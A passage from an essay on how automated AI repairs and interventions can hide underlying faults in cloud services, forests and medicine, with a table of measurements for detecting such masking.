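AI can also record information that people would otherwise lose when repairs are automatic. An engineer who restarts a server at night may write one line about it, whereas an agent can log every symptom, test and change. Suppose a company has 1,000 automatic repairs and five outages a year. Under the alarm standard used earlier for counting incidents, a manager who tracked repairs could notice a doubling in their rate within five days. Noticing a doubling in the rate of outages would take 2.6 years.

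*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) notes that reports on past incidents reveal recurring patterns. According to *TSG Suggester* (2026), a large share of cloud incidents are repeats for which engineers already have a correct procedure. An agent that finds the procedure quickly shortens the outage. If it also counts the repeats, engineers can see which faults they have never properly fixed.

AI can find faults before they cause any failure. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that November's outages came while AI was speeding up the discovery of bugs. Fixing those bugs should make systems safer, but each fix is also a change that could go wrong. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents. AI agents could also help by running many more fault-injection experiments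 than engineers have time for.

AI can help forest managers choose where to thin trees and light prescribed burns. Axios reports that Léonard Boussioux and colleagues at the University of Washington are forecasting how several fires would develop over two weeks under different levels of suppression. They want to help officials decide where to send crews, but such forecasts might also identify fires likely to stay mild. AI could then add to the fuel or reduce it, depending on whether officials let any fires burn.

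### Measurements that would reveal masking

A company cannot tell from a falling number of outages whether automation is removing faults or hiding them, but other measurements can help.

| Measurement | Sign of masking |
|---|---|
| Repairs per hour for each fault | The same fault needs more and more repairs while customers notice nothing |
| Share of repairs with a confirmed cause | Most repairs end as soon as the symptoms stop |
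| Extra load the system can carry, found by testing | The margin shrinks while outages stay rare |
| Performance with automation switched off | People do worse than before the automation arrived |
| Mistakes that different models share | The model that checks repairs misses the same faults as the one that makes them |
| Fuel per hectare in forests with smoke cameras | Fuel grows faster than in similar forests without cameras |

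Repairs per hour can also rise for harmless reasons. If the payment service had twice as many customers, it would need twice as many restarts even if the fault were no worse. Restarts per million payments would show whether the fault was getting worse, and a load test would show how much margin was left.

Switching automation off is riskier, so a company should do it at a quiet time and be ready to switch it back on. Detecting a loss of skill may also take many trials. Researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before the tool arrived, and another 820 without it afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in detection rates as large as the one in Poland. They could also pick some centres at random to receive the tool months later than the others. If detection without AI fell only at the centres that had the tool, a nationwide change in patients could not explain the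 fall.
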